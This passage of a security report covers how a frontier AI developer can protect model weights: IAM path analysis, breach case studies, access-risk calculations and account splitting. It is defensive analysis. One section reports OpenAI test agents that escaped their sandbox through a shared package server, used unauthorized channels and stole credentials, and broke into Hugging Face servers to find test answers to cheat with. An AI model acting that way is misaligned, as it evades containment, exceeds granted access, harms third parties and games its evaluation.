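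These results show that real organizations have paths their engineers don't know about. They are weaker evidence about isolation between accounts, because each of the security team's requests concerned a target in a single account. The search also stopped at ten steps and did not try to rule out longer paths. Shevrin and Margalit acknowledge that their model leaves out some AWS features and can raise false alarms.

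*Interactive Greybox Penetration Testing for Cloud Access Control using IAM Modeling* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different way to search for these attacks, combining a model of permissions with reinforcement learning.

Following roles still doesn't show where the data can go. For example, eval-loader might save a copy of the weights in a test-results bucket that eval-reader is allowed to read, and neither role would break the rule about the weights bucket. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) addresses this kind of problem for internet-connected devices and reports no earlier work on checking for it in that setting. Until similar tools exist for AI workloads, the developer has to check separately where each role that reads weights can write.

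### What the tools leave out

**Stolen sessions.** A policy check can't detect that someone has stolen a live eval-loader session. The thief can read the weights even though the proof that only eval-loader can read them is still correct. The developer can run a path search from any role to see what someone who stole it could reach, but needs monitoring to detect an actual theft.

A Kubernetes cluster has its own rules about who can start programs or run commands in them. If those rules let a researcher run a command inside the program that loads the model, the researcher can use eval-loader's permissions. A tool that reads only the cloud's policies will miss this, so the developer has to add the cluster's permissions to the graph.

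A solver checks the rule as written, which may not be what the engineer meant. For example, *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS looks for a limited set of trusted accounts, users or networks in a policy and treats access beyond that set as "public". A bucket open to every researcher in one trusted account could therefore pass a check for public access. The developer needs a second person to review each rule and should test the rule on a deliberately bad policy to make sure the policy fails.

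### Properties to check in the ten-account layout

A developer can write its own rules if the ready-made ones don't fit. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe how a software company used a solver to check that its own employees and accounts could not access customer data. The hypothetical developer could start with these rules:

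1. In the evaluation account, only eval-loader can read the weights bucket. In the training and inference accounts, only the one approved role can.
2. Only those three roles can decrypt weights, whether through the key's policy or a grant, apart from a custody member with temporary approval.
3. Nobody outside the organization can read files or use keys in any account that holds weights.
4. No role in the research sandbox can gain the use of a role that reads weights, even after several steps.
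5. No single role can change both the weights bucket's policy and the key's policy, directly or by taking on other roles.
6. No role that reads weights can write to a place that researchers can read, except through the program that exports approved results.
7. Nobody can alter or delete the stored logs, including the administrators of the log-archive account.
8. Eval-loader can still read and decrypt the model under test. Without this rule, a policy that blocked everyone would pass all the others.

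## Breaches that began with one engineer's or one service's credentials

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts. RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, so whether weights have been stolen depends partly on whether a leak counts as a theft. Most of the evidence on how account boundaries perform under attack therefore comes from thefts of customer records, source code or cryptocurrency, and applies to model weights by analogy.

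### Model theft in 2026

Attackers have taken models since then, though apparently not the largest ones. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a Google report on several extortion cases that Mandiant investigated in one quarter. The attackers took proprietary models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One healthcare company lost drug research and a proprietary model to a group that threatened to publish both. SecurityBrief US mentions another victim in the same report, an AI media-generation company that lost source code, "model scripts" and secrets.

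In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, disclosed that an intruder had reached some customers' "incomplete" model weights. These might be checkpoints from unfinished training runs or files with parts missing. A checkpoint from late in a run can be nearly as useful as the finished model.

None of these victims is a frontier developer that lost its best model. Google Cloud reported no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups (skilled attackers, often working for governments) in the last months of 2025, but it did see frequent attempts to copy models through their outputs. As of mid-November 2026, no frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights.

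### A developer's token and an AWS administrator role

The best-documented case began on one developer's computer and ended with attackers in full control of a production cloud. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) reconstructs the attack from a Mandiant investigation. In August 2025, attackers inserted malicious code into Nx, a popular programming package. An employee of the victim, which Google does not name, opened a code editor with an Nx plugin. The plugin updated itself, and the malicious code stole the employee's GitHub token, a credential for the company's code repositories.

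A group that Google calls UNC6426 turned the token into administrator access:

1. Two days after the theft, it explored the company's GitHub repositories and obtained the credentials of a service account there.
2. On the third day, it used that service account to get temporary AWS credentials. The company had set up AWS to trust its GitHub pipelines, so the exchange worked as designed.
3. The credentials belonged to a deployment role that could create other roles. The group created one with full administrator rights.

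All this took less than 72 hours. The group copied files from storage buckets, decrypted application keys, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed three days after the initial theft and quickly removed the intruders.

The boundary between GitHub and AWS failed because the deployment role had too many permissions. In the ten-account layout, deployment roles can update software but can't change policies, and the weights and key accounts don't accept GitHub's tokens at all. An intruder with the same stolen token would therefore gain much less access. After the breach, Google similarly advised that a deployment role that only updates existing infrastructure should not have permission to create roles or new sets of resources.

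If an engineer had relaxed that rule for the training account, the intruder could have become its administrator and read the current run's checkpoints. The layout also doesn't protect the source code, so a thief who had already stolen weights elsewhere could learn the model's architecture from the published repositories.

### A developer's workstation and a cryptocurrency theft

Google Cloud's report also covers UNC4899, a North Korean group that stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency. The group reached a workstation through deception and a connection between a personal and a corporate device, then moved into the company's Kubernetes cluster.

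There the group changed the build system's settings to make it write service account tokens to its logs. One token belonged to a powerful build account. The group used it to cross between namespaces, the divisions that keep programs apart within a cluster, and reached a program that managed customers' identities and wallets. That program's settings contained a permanent database password. The group used the password to get into the database, reset the passwords and second factors of several valuable accounts, and withdrew the money.

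The boundaries that failed here were inside a cluster, where the cloud's account policies have little effect. The ten-account layout would slow such an intruder by keeping the build system in a different account from the weights. But the training account probably also contains a large cluster, and an intruder who gained similar control there would already be in the account where the model is trained.

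Tokens in logs are also a problem for this layout, because it copies every account's logs to the log-archive account. A security analyst with permission only to read logs could use any live token copied there. The developer should have software remove credentials from each log before it leaves the account that produced it.

### Salesloft Drift and the tokens a vendor holds

Many companies had connected Drift, a sales-chat application from Salesloft, to their Salesforce customer databases. Each connection used an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another without a password. In 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 obtained these tokens and used them to export customer data in bulk from many companies' Salesforce accounts.

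Each customer had given Drift access to its own Salesforce account, so the attackers didn't have to break through the separation between customers. Attackers got in through compromised third-party relationships like this one in 21% of the cloud-related cases that Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025, according to Google Cloud.

In the ten-account layout, the vendor that tracks training costs can read only billing data, so anyone who stole the vendor's credentials could see the developer's spending but not its model.

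### Fireworks AI and three of its customers

The breach at Fireworks is the closest of these cases to an attack on a model developer. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents. On October 6, 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Fireworks has not said how the intruder obtained them.

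The credentials gave access to evaluation job settings in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored API keys and other secrets in those settings. Separate accounts gave little protection against an internal credential that worked in several of them.

In the second incident, on October 24, an intruder went through an outside cloud provider to reach research and development machines it hosted for Fireworks. The intruder ran an unauthorized program on them, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files.

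Fireworks first said it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models or datasets. On November 9, more than a month after discovering the first incident, it said the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and the incomplete weights for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks linked the activity to criminals who resell access to language models, so the intruder may not have been looking for weights.

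In the ten-account layout, the first incident would be like losing a powerful credential in the inference account. The intruder might get the released model, but not the next one. The second incident would be like a break-in at the research sandbox, which holds no copy of the big model.

Three customers traced their own breaches to Fireworks, although David notes that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three. The productivity company Notion said the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI.

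Uber had built a cloud environment for the vendor. On October 7, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and began containing it, someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' license data there. Uber's alerts never went off. The company learned of the problem on October 9 and cut the connection. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers.

Giving a vendor its own environment is sensible, but it can't protect the data the customer puts there. Likewise, if the hypothetical developer gave its weights to an outside company to run, a thief with that company's credentials could read them, however well the developer had arranged its own ten accounts.

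Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a single storage bucket, with permission only to read. This was a narrow grant of the kind that security guides recommend. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* explains how it still led further:

1. The attacker used the key to copy records of programming sessions with Cursor's AI agents. Some records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
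2. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's internal software tools, which held archived code and support data.
3. On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it.

Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production environment or its customers' code repositories, so the boundary around its most important systems apparently held. But the files in the read-only bucket gave the attacker a way into other systems. A search of the permissions graph would have shown Fireworks' access to the bucket but no path from there to anything else.

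An AI developer produces the same kind of records in large numbers when it trains models to write code. If researchers can read these records, any credential in them could be used to get from the researchers' account into another. Temporary credentials reduce this risk a great deal because those in old records have expired, but permanent ones can remain useful for years. Google Cloud describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 breach at a password-management company.

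The tampered extension also tried to install a backdoor on each user's computer. If one of the 200 researchers had installed the extension, the attacker could have acted as that researcher in every account they were signed in to.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In a July 2026 breach, the intruder was a group of AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well several models, with some safeguards reduced, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI says an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the breach.

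The agents started without a stolen credential. They worked in a test environment that had no direct internet access but could reach a shared server for software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already using that server unexpectedly in May to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then escaped the test environment through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same server.

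In its August summary of the findings, OpenAI says the models communicated through unauthorized channels, gained internet access and accessed systems that belonged to third parties.

According to OpenAI's July statement, the models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test and looked for secret information they could use to cheat. In at least one case, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to run programs on Hugging Face's servers.

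They entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and lost access on July 13. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's early statement, which describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services.

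Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI's security team also found the activity, but the company had missed or did not act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The first boundary failed because systems on both sides of it used the same server, and ten accounts could fail in the same way. The untrusted-code account contains no weights or credentials, but programs there need software packages. If those packages came from a server that the training account also used, a flaw in that server could connect the two accounts without any change to their permissions. The developer should therefore give the untrusted-code account its own package server, load it in advance with approved packages and block its access to the internet.

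This would make it much harder for the agents to reach the developer's weights. It would not have helped Hugging Face once the agents were on the internet, because the developer's account layout does not control what happens in another company's systems.

### Whether ten accounts would have helped

The last column of the table gives estimates of what would happen if an attacker with the same starting point targeted the hypothetical developer's weights. These estimates assume that the developer runs the layout as designed, without forgotten exceptions.

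| Case | First access | What failed | Loss | Effect of the ten-account layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6426 | A developer's GitHub token | A deployment role could create administrators | Stored files, servers, source code | Contained, except for source code |
| UNC4899 | A developer's workstation | Divisions within a Kubernetes cluster | Several million dollars in cryptocurrency | Slowed |
| Salesloft Drift | Tokens held by a vendor's application | Customers had given the application broad access | Customer data from many companies | Contained |
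| Fireworks, October 6 | Internal credentials | One credential worked in several customers' accounts | Secrets, datasets, incomplete weights | Slowed, with the released model at risk |
| Fireworks, October 24 | An outside cloud provider | Development machines led to customer data | More customer data | Contained |
| Uber | A vendor's valid credentials | Nothing distinguished the thief from the vendor | Data on nearly 150,000 drivers | No difference for weights held by a vendor |
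| Cursor | A key given to a vendor | Files in the bucket contained other credentials | Session records, archived code, a tampered extension | Slowed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A test environment | A shared package server | Internal datasets and credentials | Slowed for the weights, no difference for Hugging Face |

In each of the three contained cases, the layout works because it blocks the one action the attacker needed. A developer with ten accounts that block all three actions would be better off than one with thirty accounts that allow them.

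Slowing an attacker is useful only if somebody reacts in time. The company that UNC6426 attacked took three days to notice, and Uber cut off its vendor two days after the theft. Copying the developer's model could take far less time. An extra day of work for the attacker would therefore help only if an earlier step, such as creating a new role or logging in unusually, triggered an automatic block.

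### Breaches that never become public

The published cases overrepresent failures. Uber notified state authorities because it had lost people's license data. A company that stops an intruder at the second account usually has nothing to report and good reasons to keep quiet. For every breach like UNC6426's, there may be many stolen tokens that got the intruder no further, so these cases can't show how often account boundaries stop an intruder.

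The source of the data also affects which attacks look common. In Mandiant's cloud-related cases from the second half of 2025, 83% of intruders got in through identity problems, such as stolen credentials or deceived employees, and only 2% through software flaws. In Google's figures for attacks on its own cloud platform over the same period, software flaws accounted for 44.5% and weak or missing credentials for 27.2%. One likely reason for the difference is that companies call Mandiant after serious intrusions, while the platform's figures include automated attacks that install cryptocurrency miners. The cases in this section all involve credentials partly because they were chosen for that, so they offer little guidance on how a developer should divide its budget between permissions and software updates.

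Some thefts are missing from the record because the victim hasn't noticed them. In 45% of Mandiant's cases, the intruders took data without making any immediate demand. Google Cloud describes an Iran-linked group that used stolen remote-access credentials to stay inside one organization for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data. That is more than the 0.5 TB version of the developer's model. Averaged over two years, it comes to about:

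1 TB ÷ 63 million seconds = 16 kilobytes a second

At 16 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about a year to take the 0.5 TB version, and better models would probably exist by then. The developer should still limit the total amount of data that can leave the evaluation account each month, because the account's speed limit of 0.1 megabytes a second is about six times higher than that rate and wouldn't stop the theft.

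## How finely to split the accounts

The damage in those breaches depended on how much a single credential could access, which the number of accounts doesn't determine. A simple model shows when splitting the accounts further protects the weights and when it makes no difference.

### Expected loss and worst case

For each principal, take the chance p that an attacker gains control of it within a year, and the value V of everything in its blast radius. Then:

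expected yearly loss = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

worst case = the largest single V

Suppose the hypothetical developer's weights are worth 100 points. A researcher who can copy them has access worth 100 points, and one who can't has access worth 1 point. Each of the 200 researchers has an assumed 1% chance a year of losing control of their login, and one loss doesn't make another more likely.

- If all 200 can copy the weights: 200 × 0.01 × 100 = 200 points a year
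- If only 20 can: (20 × 0.01 × 100) + (180 × 0.01 × 1) = 21.8 points a year

Restricting access makes theft less likely, but the worst case remains 100 points because somebody can still reach the whole model.

An expected loss of 200 points is twice what the weights are worth, because the sum counts the same file again for every login that an attacker takes over. For a single file, it is more useful to work out the chance that an attacker takes over at least one of the n logins that can copy it:

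1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People who can copy the weights | If p is 0.1% | If p is 1% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 4% | 19% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 40 | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

These are the chances that a thief gets a login. To take the weights, the thief still has to get past any second approver and the limits on outgoing data.

Sella Nevo, director of the RAND center behind the 2024 report on model weights, makes a similar estimate in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He doubts that the head of an AI company has 50 employees whom they are even 98% sure would not steal the weights. With 50 such employees, the chance of a leak would still be almost two-thirds if all of them could read the weights. Nevo calls the estimate somewhat simplistic. It also doesn't specify a time period, and it covers only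 people who choose to steal or give in to pressure, so his 2% and the 1% here measure different things.

The number of accounts doesn't appear in the formula. Even if only twenty people in the custody and engineering teams are supposed to reach the weights, all 200 researchers can reach them in a few steps if eval-submit can attach "any role in this account". The chance is then 87% again, whether the developer has ten accounts or sixty. The developer should therefore find n by searching the permissions graph, not by reading the policy on the weights bucket.

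If only 20 people have access, a determined group will find out who they are and target them, which raises p for each. But p would have to rise to almost 10% before the 20 were as risky as 200 people at 1%. The developer can also protect 20 people more easily, by giving them managed computers and monitoring them more closely.

### When many logins fail together

A malicious update to a tool that everyone installs can compromise many people. According to Nevo, the SolarWinds attackers got a backdoor into 18,000 organizations this way, then picked more than 200 of them for further attack.

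If each researcher's 1% risk came entirely from shared events like this, the chance that an attacker takes over at least one of the 200 logins in a given year would fall from 87% to 1%. But when such an event did happen, the attacker would hold all 200 logins at once.

This matters most for controls that need two people's approval. If the four custody team members' logins are stolen independently, the chance that an attacker gets two or more of them in the same year is about 0.06%. If all four are always stolen together, the chance is 1%, roughly 17 times higher, and the second approver adds no protection.

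A real developer faces both kinds of risk. If q is the yearly chance of a shared event that compromises everyone, the chance of losing at least one login with access is:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

With q at 5% and p at 1%, the result is 87% for 200 people, 22% for 20, 9% for four and about 6% for one. Past a certain point, removing people from the list achieves little, and the developer has to reduce q instead.

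A separate sign-in directory for the people who can reach the weights reduces q, as does a separate source of software for their computers. Adding more accounts doesn't reduce q if they all rely on the same sign-in system, build pipeline or package server.

### Splitting by function

The ten-account layout splits accounts by function. AWS advises against organizing accounts by team, and its *Best practices for a multi-account environment* extends that advice to groups of accounts, recommending that the accounts in each group share a common set of controls.

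Splitting accounts by function protects weights well because most functions don't need the weight file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force, lists training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research as the systems that do. It places research experiments run by AI models outside the protected area. The ten-account layout has nearly the same boundary, with its research sandbox outside it.

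Accounts with a single function also allow stricter guardrail policies. AWS gives the example of a customer that keeps all its public storage buckets in designated accounts and can then prohibit public buckets everywhere else. If everything were in one account, the customer would have to write an exception for each public bucket.

### Splitting by model

The developer has only one large model so far. If it later had four, worth 25 points each, it could give each model its own set of accounts. Whether this helps depends on how many people end up with access and how different the models are. In the table, p is 1% and the loss of each model counts only once.

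| Arrangement | People who can copy a model | Chance of losing a login with access | Most that one login can take | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 people can copy all four models | 20 | 18% | 100 points | 18 points |
| Each model has 5 of those 20 people | 20 | 18% | 25 points | 5 points |
| Each model has its own 20 people | 80 | 55% | 25 points | 18 points |
| Each model has its own 20 people, but the models are near-copies | 80 | 55% | 90 points | About 50 points |

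In the second row, splitting by model works as intended. An attacker is just as likely to get a login with access, but that login opens one model instead of four.

The third row shows the result of giving every model a full team of its own. An attacker with one login can still take at most 25 points, but the developer is three times as likely to lose a login that can copy a model, so the expected loss is no lower than with one shared set of accounts. Splitting by model reduces the expected loss only if fewer people can copy each model than before.

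Splitting does the most harm when the models are near-copies, such as a chat version and a programming version trained from the same base. A thief who steals either one gets most of what the developer wanted to protect, so the extra boundaries protect little, while the extra people add risk. The developer should keep such versions together and use separate accounts for models that differ a lot in capability. The ten-account layout already separates the released model in the inference account from the unreleased one in training.

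Models are also rarely equal in value. If the newest model were worth 85 of the 100 points, moving the three older ones to other accounts would reduce the worst-case loss only from 100 to 85.

### Splitting by team or by person

If the developer divided its 200 researchers into five teams of 40 and gave each team an account with a copy of the weights, all 200 could still reach a copy. The chance of losing a login with access would remain 87%, and there would be five copies to protect instead of one.

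A split by team is more useful for research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), recommends compartmentalization as the main way to protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. As RAND explains, a company can keep its weights on secured servers, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. If each of the five teams could read only its own fifth of the sensitive code and documents, one stolen login would expose about a fifth of them. Separate accounts don't stop colleagues from sharing secrets in conversation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that strict compartments would greatly restrict ordinary research. A developer could combine the two approaches by splitting the weights accounts by function and the code by team.

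The developer could go further and give every researcher a personal sandbox account. AWS says sandbox accounts typically have no connection to a company's other services and no access to its internal data, which makes them easy to hand out. An intruder who took over one researcher's account would find only that person's experiments.

Personal accounts don't make the weights any safer, because the shared sandbox had no copy of them. They could make the weights less safe. Researchers still need to start tests, so the trust policy on eval-submit would have to accept roles from 200 accounts instead of one, and an engineer tired of updating the list might let in the whole organization. With 209 accounts, there would also be 43,472 directed pairs to check. Personal accounts make sense for a company whose researchers work on separate things, or one that already creates and configures accounts automatically.

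### How many people need the weights

The argument for broad access is that training a frontier model takes many people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that collecting data and training a model involve many teams, so many people have access to the weights. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the AI companies he thought took security most seriously. He considered that far too many, but accepted that in some sense they did need it for their work, and mentioned model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers.

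These accounts show that many people need to work with the weights. They don't show that many people need to be able to copy them. Anyone who uses a public chatbot is also using its weights, through an interface that returns only text. Rodriguez and Harris report three ways that Nevo would extend this idea to a company's own staff:

- **Approved programs.** Security experts review a program in advance, and staff can run only that program on the weights. A company might need 50 or so of these for different tasks.
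- **A limit on output.** Researchers can run any code they like on a secure server, but the server sends back very little data, perhaps 100 bits a second.
- **A secure room.** People who need to read large amounts of the weights do so on an isolated network and leave without the data.

Whether an output limit of 100 bits a second is practical depends on what the researcher asks for. The data for a chart with 1,000 points, at 16 bits each, would arrive in under three minutes, and the researcher's own computer could draw the chart. A 100-kilobyte picture of the same chart would take more than two hours. A thief using one connection would need about 1,270 years to take the 0.5 TB version of the developer's model. Using all 200 researchers' connections at once would cut that to a little over six years, so the developer should limit the total output rate as well as the rate of each connection.

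Some employees whom Nevo's team interviewed complained about having to use only predefined code. Nevo also notes a dispute over whether some interpretability research needs free access to large parts of the weights. An engineer investigating why a training run failed may not know in advance which program to ask for.

On balance, the evidence favors letting only a few people copy the weights. When Nevo said "hundreds", he was describing how companies worked in 2024, and Anthropic has since reduced the number of people with standing access. People in most of the jobs he mentioned could probably use one of the three interfaces most of the time. For the hypothetical developer, 20 people who can copy the weights seems a reasonable target, and the other 180 could work through interfaces.

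Those 20 people don't need constant access either. Google DeepMind's paper recommends granting access only for as long as each person needs it, which the custody team already does through time-limited requests.

### Accounts that share a GPU cluster

The layout depends on each account having its own machines. GPUs are expensive, so a developer may want to run several accounts' jobs on one cluster. A program called a scheduler then assigns each job to a machine.

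Suppose the hypothetical developer let evaluation jobs use idle GPUs in the training cluster. The evaluation account would still have its own policies and administrators. But an evaluation job might run on a machine whose identity can read the current run's checkpoints, and a program on that machine could use that identity. The scheduler can start programs on every machine in the cluster, so an intruder who controlled it could act as any of the jobs. As with other permissions inside a cluster, checking the accounts' policies would not reveal this access.

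*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a similar problem in office networks. Administrators often automated a task, such as updating software, by having a script log in to every machine with one powerful account. An intruder on any of those machines could take the account's credentials from memory and use them on all the others. The paper recommends creating a temporary local account on each machine, using it for the task and then deleting it. This took fewer than 20 lines of new code in the script tested.

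A cluster scheduler can follow the same principle by giving each job its own short-lived identity and never leaving the scheduler's credentials on a machine. This helps against a stolen credential but not against a flaw in the scheduler itself. In 2024, Nevo considered machine-learning software unusually insecure and said that some key tools were not meant for secure environments, according to their documentation. Jobs allowed to read the weights should therefore have their own scheduler and run on separate machines from other jobs.

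Dividing the machines costs money. If the developer rented 10,000 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each and reserved 2,000 of them for evaluation, which used them half the time, 1,000 would be idle on average:

1,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2 = $17.5 million a year

That is a noticeable sum even next to the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra, nearly $200 million. The developer could recover some of it by erasing idle machines and moving them to another account, but the move takes time and someone has to check that the erasure worked. Splitting the cluster again for each team or model would leave more GPUs idle, because each group would need spare machines for its own busiest periods.

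### Six thousand accounts and three people

The best evidence that a company can run many accounts comes from ProGlove, which makes wearable barcode scanners and gives every customer a separate AWS account. ProGlove's *A 100% Silo'd architecture?* describes the design when the company had just over 2,000 accounts. Blank's *6,000 AWS accounts, three people, one platform*, a post on AWS's own blog, reports that three people now manage roughly 6,000 accounts, which run about 1 million small programs. Blank works at ProGlove, and AWS sells the services involved, so both have reasons to present the design favorably.

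Almost everything is automated. A workflow creates each account and sets up its roles and guardrail policies, and one pipeline installs new software in thousands of accounts. Closing accounts is less automated because staff run scripts for it at regular intervals.

According to InfoQ's *AWS Details How One Customer Scaled to One Million Lambda Functions* (2026), ProGlove noticed the extra work of managing separate accounts once it had more than 50. Its automation later cut the cost of an idle account to under $1 a month, or less than $6,000 a month for 6,000 idle accounts. Neither staff time nor money would therefore stop a frontier developer from opening thirty accounts instead of ten.

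However, ProGlove's accounts are much easier to run than a frontier developer's would be. They all hold copies of the same services, so the team can solve a problem once and apply the solution everywhere. Each of the developer's ten accounts does a different job and needs its own policies.

ProGlove's customers also have no reason to read one another's data, but the developer's accounts exist partly to pass a model from one to the next. Every transfer requires a trust relationship between accounts. ProGlove's experience is therefore evidence about the work of running accounts, not about keeping them isolated when they share a valuable file.

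The costs differ too. ProGlove mostly uses services that charge only when they run. Blank warns that even the smallest always-on virtual machine costs about $3, or $3,000 across 1,000 accounts. One idle machine with eight GPUs would cost the hypothetical developer about $11,700 a month, at the same assumed $2 an hour per GPU.

ProGlove's system also shows how thousands of separate accounts can fail together. Early on, timers started the same program in every account at the same moment, causing what the engineers called a "self-inflicted DDoS", a flood of requests that overloads a system. They fixed it by spreading out the start times. An attacker who took over the central pipeline could presumably send malicious code to the same accounts.

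### Other costs of a finer split

Cloud providers set many limits, or quotas, for each account. This helps security because a runaway or hijacked job in the sandbox can't use up the training account's quota. But the developer has to predict what each account will need and request increases in advance. Blank says quotas become harder to predict when spread over many accounts, and that a busy customer's account can reach its limit and have requests refused.

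New accounts also need roles that let engineers, monitoring tools and pipelines in. Blank notes that these roles can themselves become a security risk if a company doesn't design them carefully. In the hypothetical layout, an eleventh account would need at least a deployment role, a route for its logs and a role for the security team. If it handled weights, it would also need access to the weights bucket and the wrapping key.

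Having too few accounts can also cause problems. According to AWS, Pinterest long used a flat account structure, and the resulting security complexity slowed its developers. In 2022 it started moving to many accounts, which required a new management account and new tools for creating accounts and managing networks.

### When to add an account and when to remove a permission

Heat-ray gives some idea of how much a company can gain without adding boundaries. Dunagan and colleagues mapped the logins, group memberships and administrative rights in an organization with 197,631 machines, then picked 1,000 machines at random and asked how many others an intruder could reach from each. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) later used a similar measure, the share of machines an attacker can reach by following access rights from a starting point.

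From 981 of the 1,000 machines, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. Heat-ray then suggested permissions and logins to remove, and the researchers accepted those that would not stop people from doing their jobs. The number of machines from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others fell to 453 after one round and 41 after ten. The largest early gain came from removing administrative rights from groups with thousands of members. The ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 1,745 changes.

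Simpler rules did much worse. Removing rights from the groups with the most members and machines left 503 of the 1,000 starting points dangerous, and limiting where powerful accounts could log in left 776. Using both rules still left 240. A change that looks important by itself may do little if the intruder has another route, so the developer should choose changes by searching the whole graph.

The data came from one organization's office network in 2007, and the researchers used a map of that network to calculate the effect of the changes. Cloud roles work differently, and the hypothetical developer cares more about who can reach one file than about how many machines an intruder can reach. But *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces attack graphs for Microsoft's directory software back to this work and calls analyzing such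 graphs standard practice in enterprise security.

The developer should begin by listing everyone who can reach the weights, directly or in several steps. It should remove access from anyone who doesn't need it, and replace direct access with an interface for anyone who only needs to run the model. It should add an account only if the new boundary would remove more people from the list or reduce how much one of them could take, and only if the account will have its own machines and administrators.

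For example, 15 interpretability researchers and 10 evaluation engineers might all be able to copy the model in the evaluation account. Moving the researchers to a new account with its own copy would still leave 25 people able to copy the model, and the chance of losing a login with access would stay at 22%. If the researchers submitted code instead, only the 10 engineers could copy the model, and the chance would fall to just under 10% without a new account.

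A new account would be the better choice if the training account held two very different models, with ten engineers working on each and separate GPUs for each run. All 20 engineers would need every permission they had, but each could also reach the other team's model because both models were in the same account. With a second training account, a stolen login would expose only one model.

The same test can justify closing an account. If two evaluation accounts have the same administrators, run on the same cluster and load the same model, merging them removes a role that can read the weights without giving anyone new access.

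## Developers that use several cloud providers

So far, the hypothetical developer has kept all ten accounts with one cloud provider. The largest AI developers rent from several, so copies of their weights can sit in organizations that share no policies, logs or administrators.

### Who trains and serves on several clouds

In May 2026, Anthropic listed its main computing agreements. They include up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027, $30 billion of Azure capacity and a $50 billion investment in data centers with Fluidstack. Anthropic also agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

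Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, a competitor that makes the Grok models and announced the deal in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the capacity will serve Claude's paying subscribers, so the weights have to be on those machines, but it doesn't say who administers the machines. Amazon and Google also sell their own models.

Azure was OpenAI's exclusive data center provider until January 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). Converge Digest (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest funding announcement named Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as infrastructure partners. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026) reports that the partnerships support both training and inference.

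Providers that specialize in renting out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, may have simpler account systems than the three large clouds. Before sending weights to one, the developer should find out whether it can create separate accounts there, set a guardrail policy above them, log every file read and use its own encryption keys. If it can't, it should keep unreleased models elsewhere. In the second Fireworks AI breach, the intruder came in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines.

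### What stops at the provider's edge

If the developer keeps its ten accounts on AWS and also serves the model from several new Google Cloud projects, no single organization covers both. The resource control policy that blocks outsiders from the AWS weights bucket has no effect on Google's storage, so the developer needs a separate service perimeter around the copy of the weights there.

The permission rules also differ. In AWS, a broad read role normally applies only within one account. An engineer used to this could expose the weights by granting a similar role on a Google Cloud folder, because the role would apply to every project in that folder.

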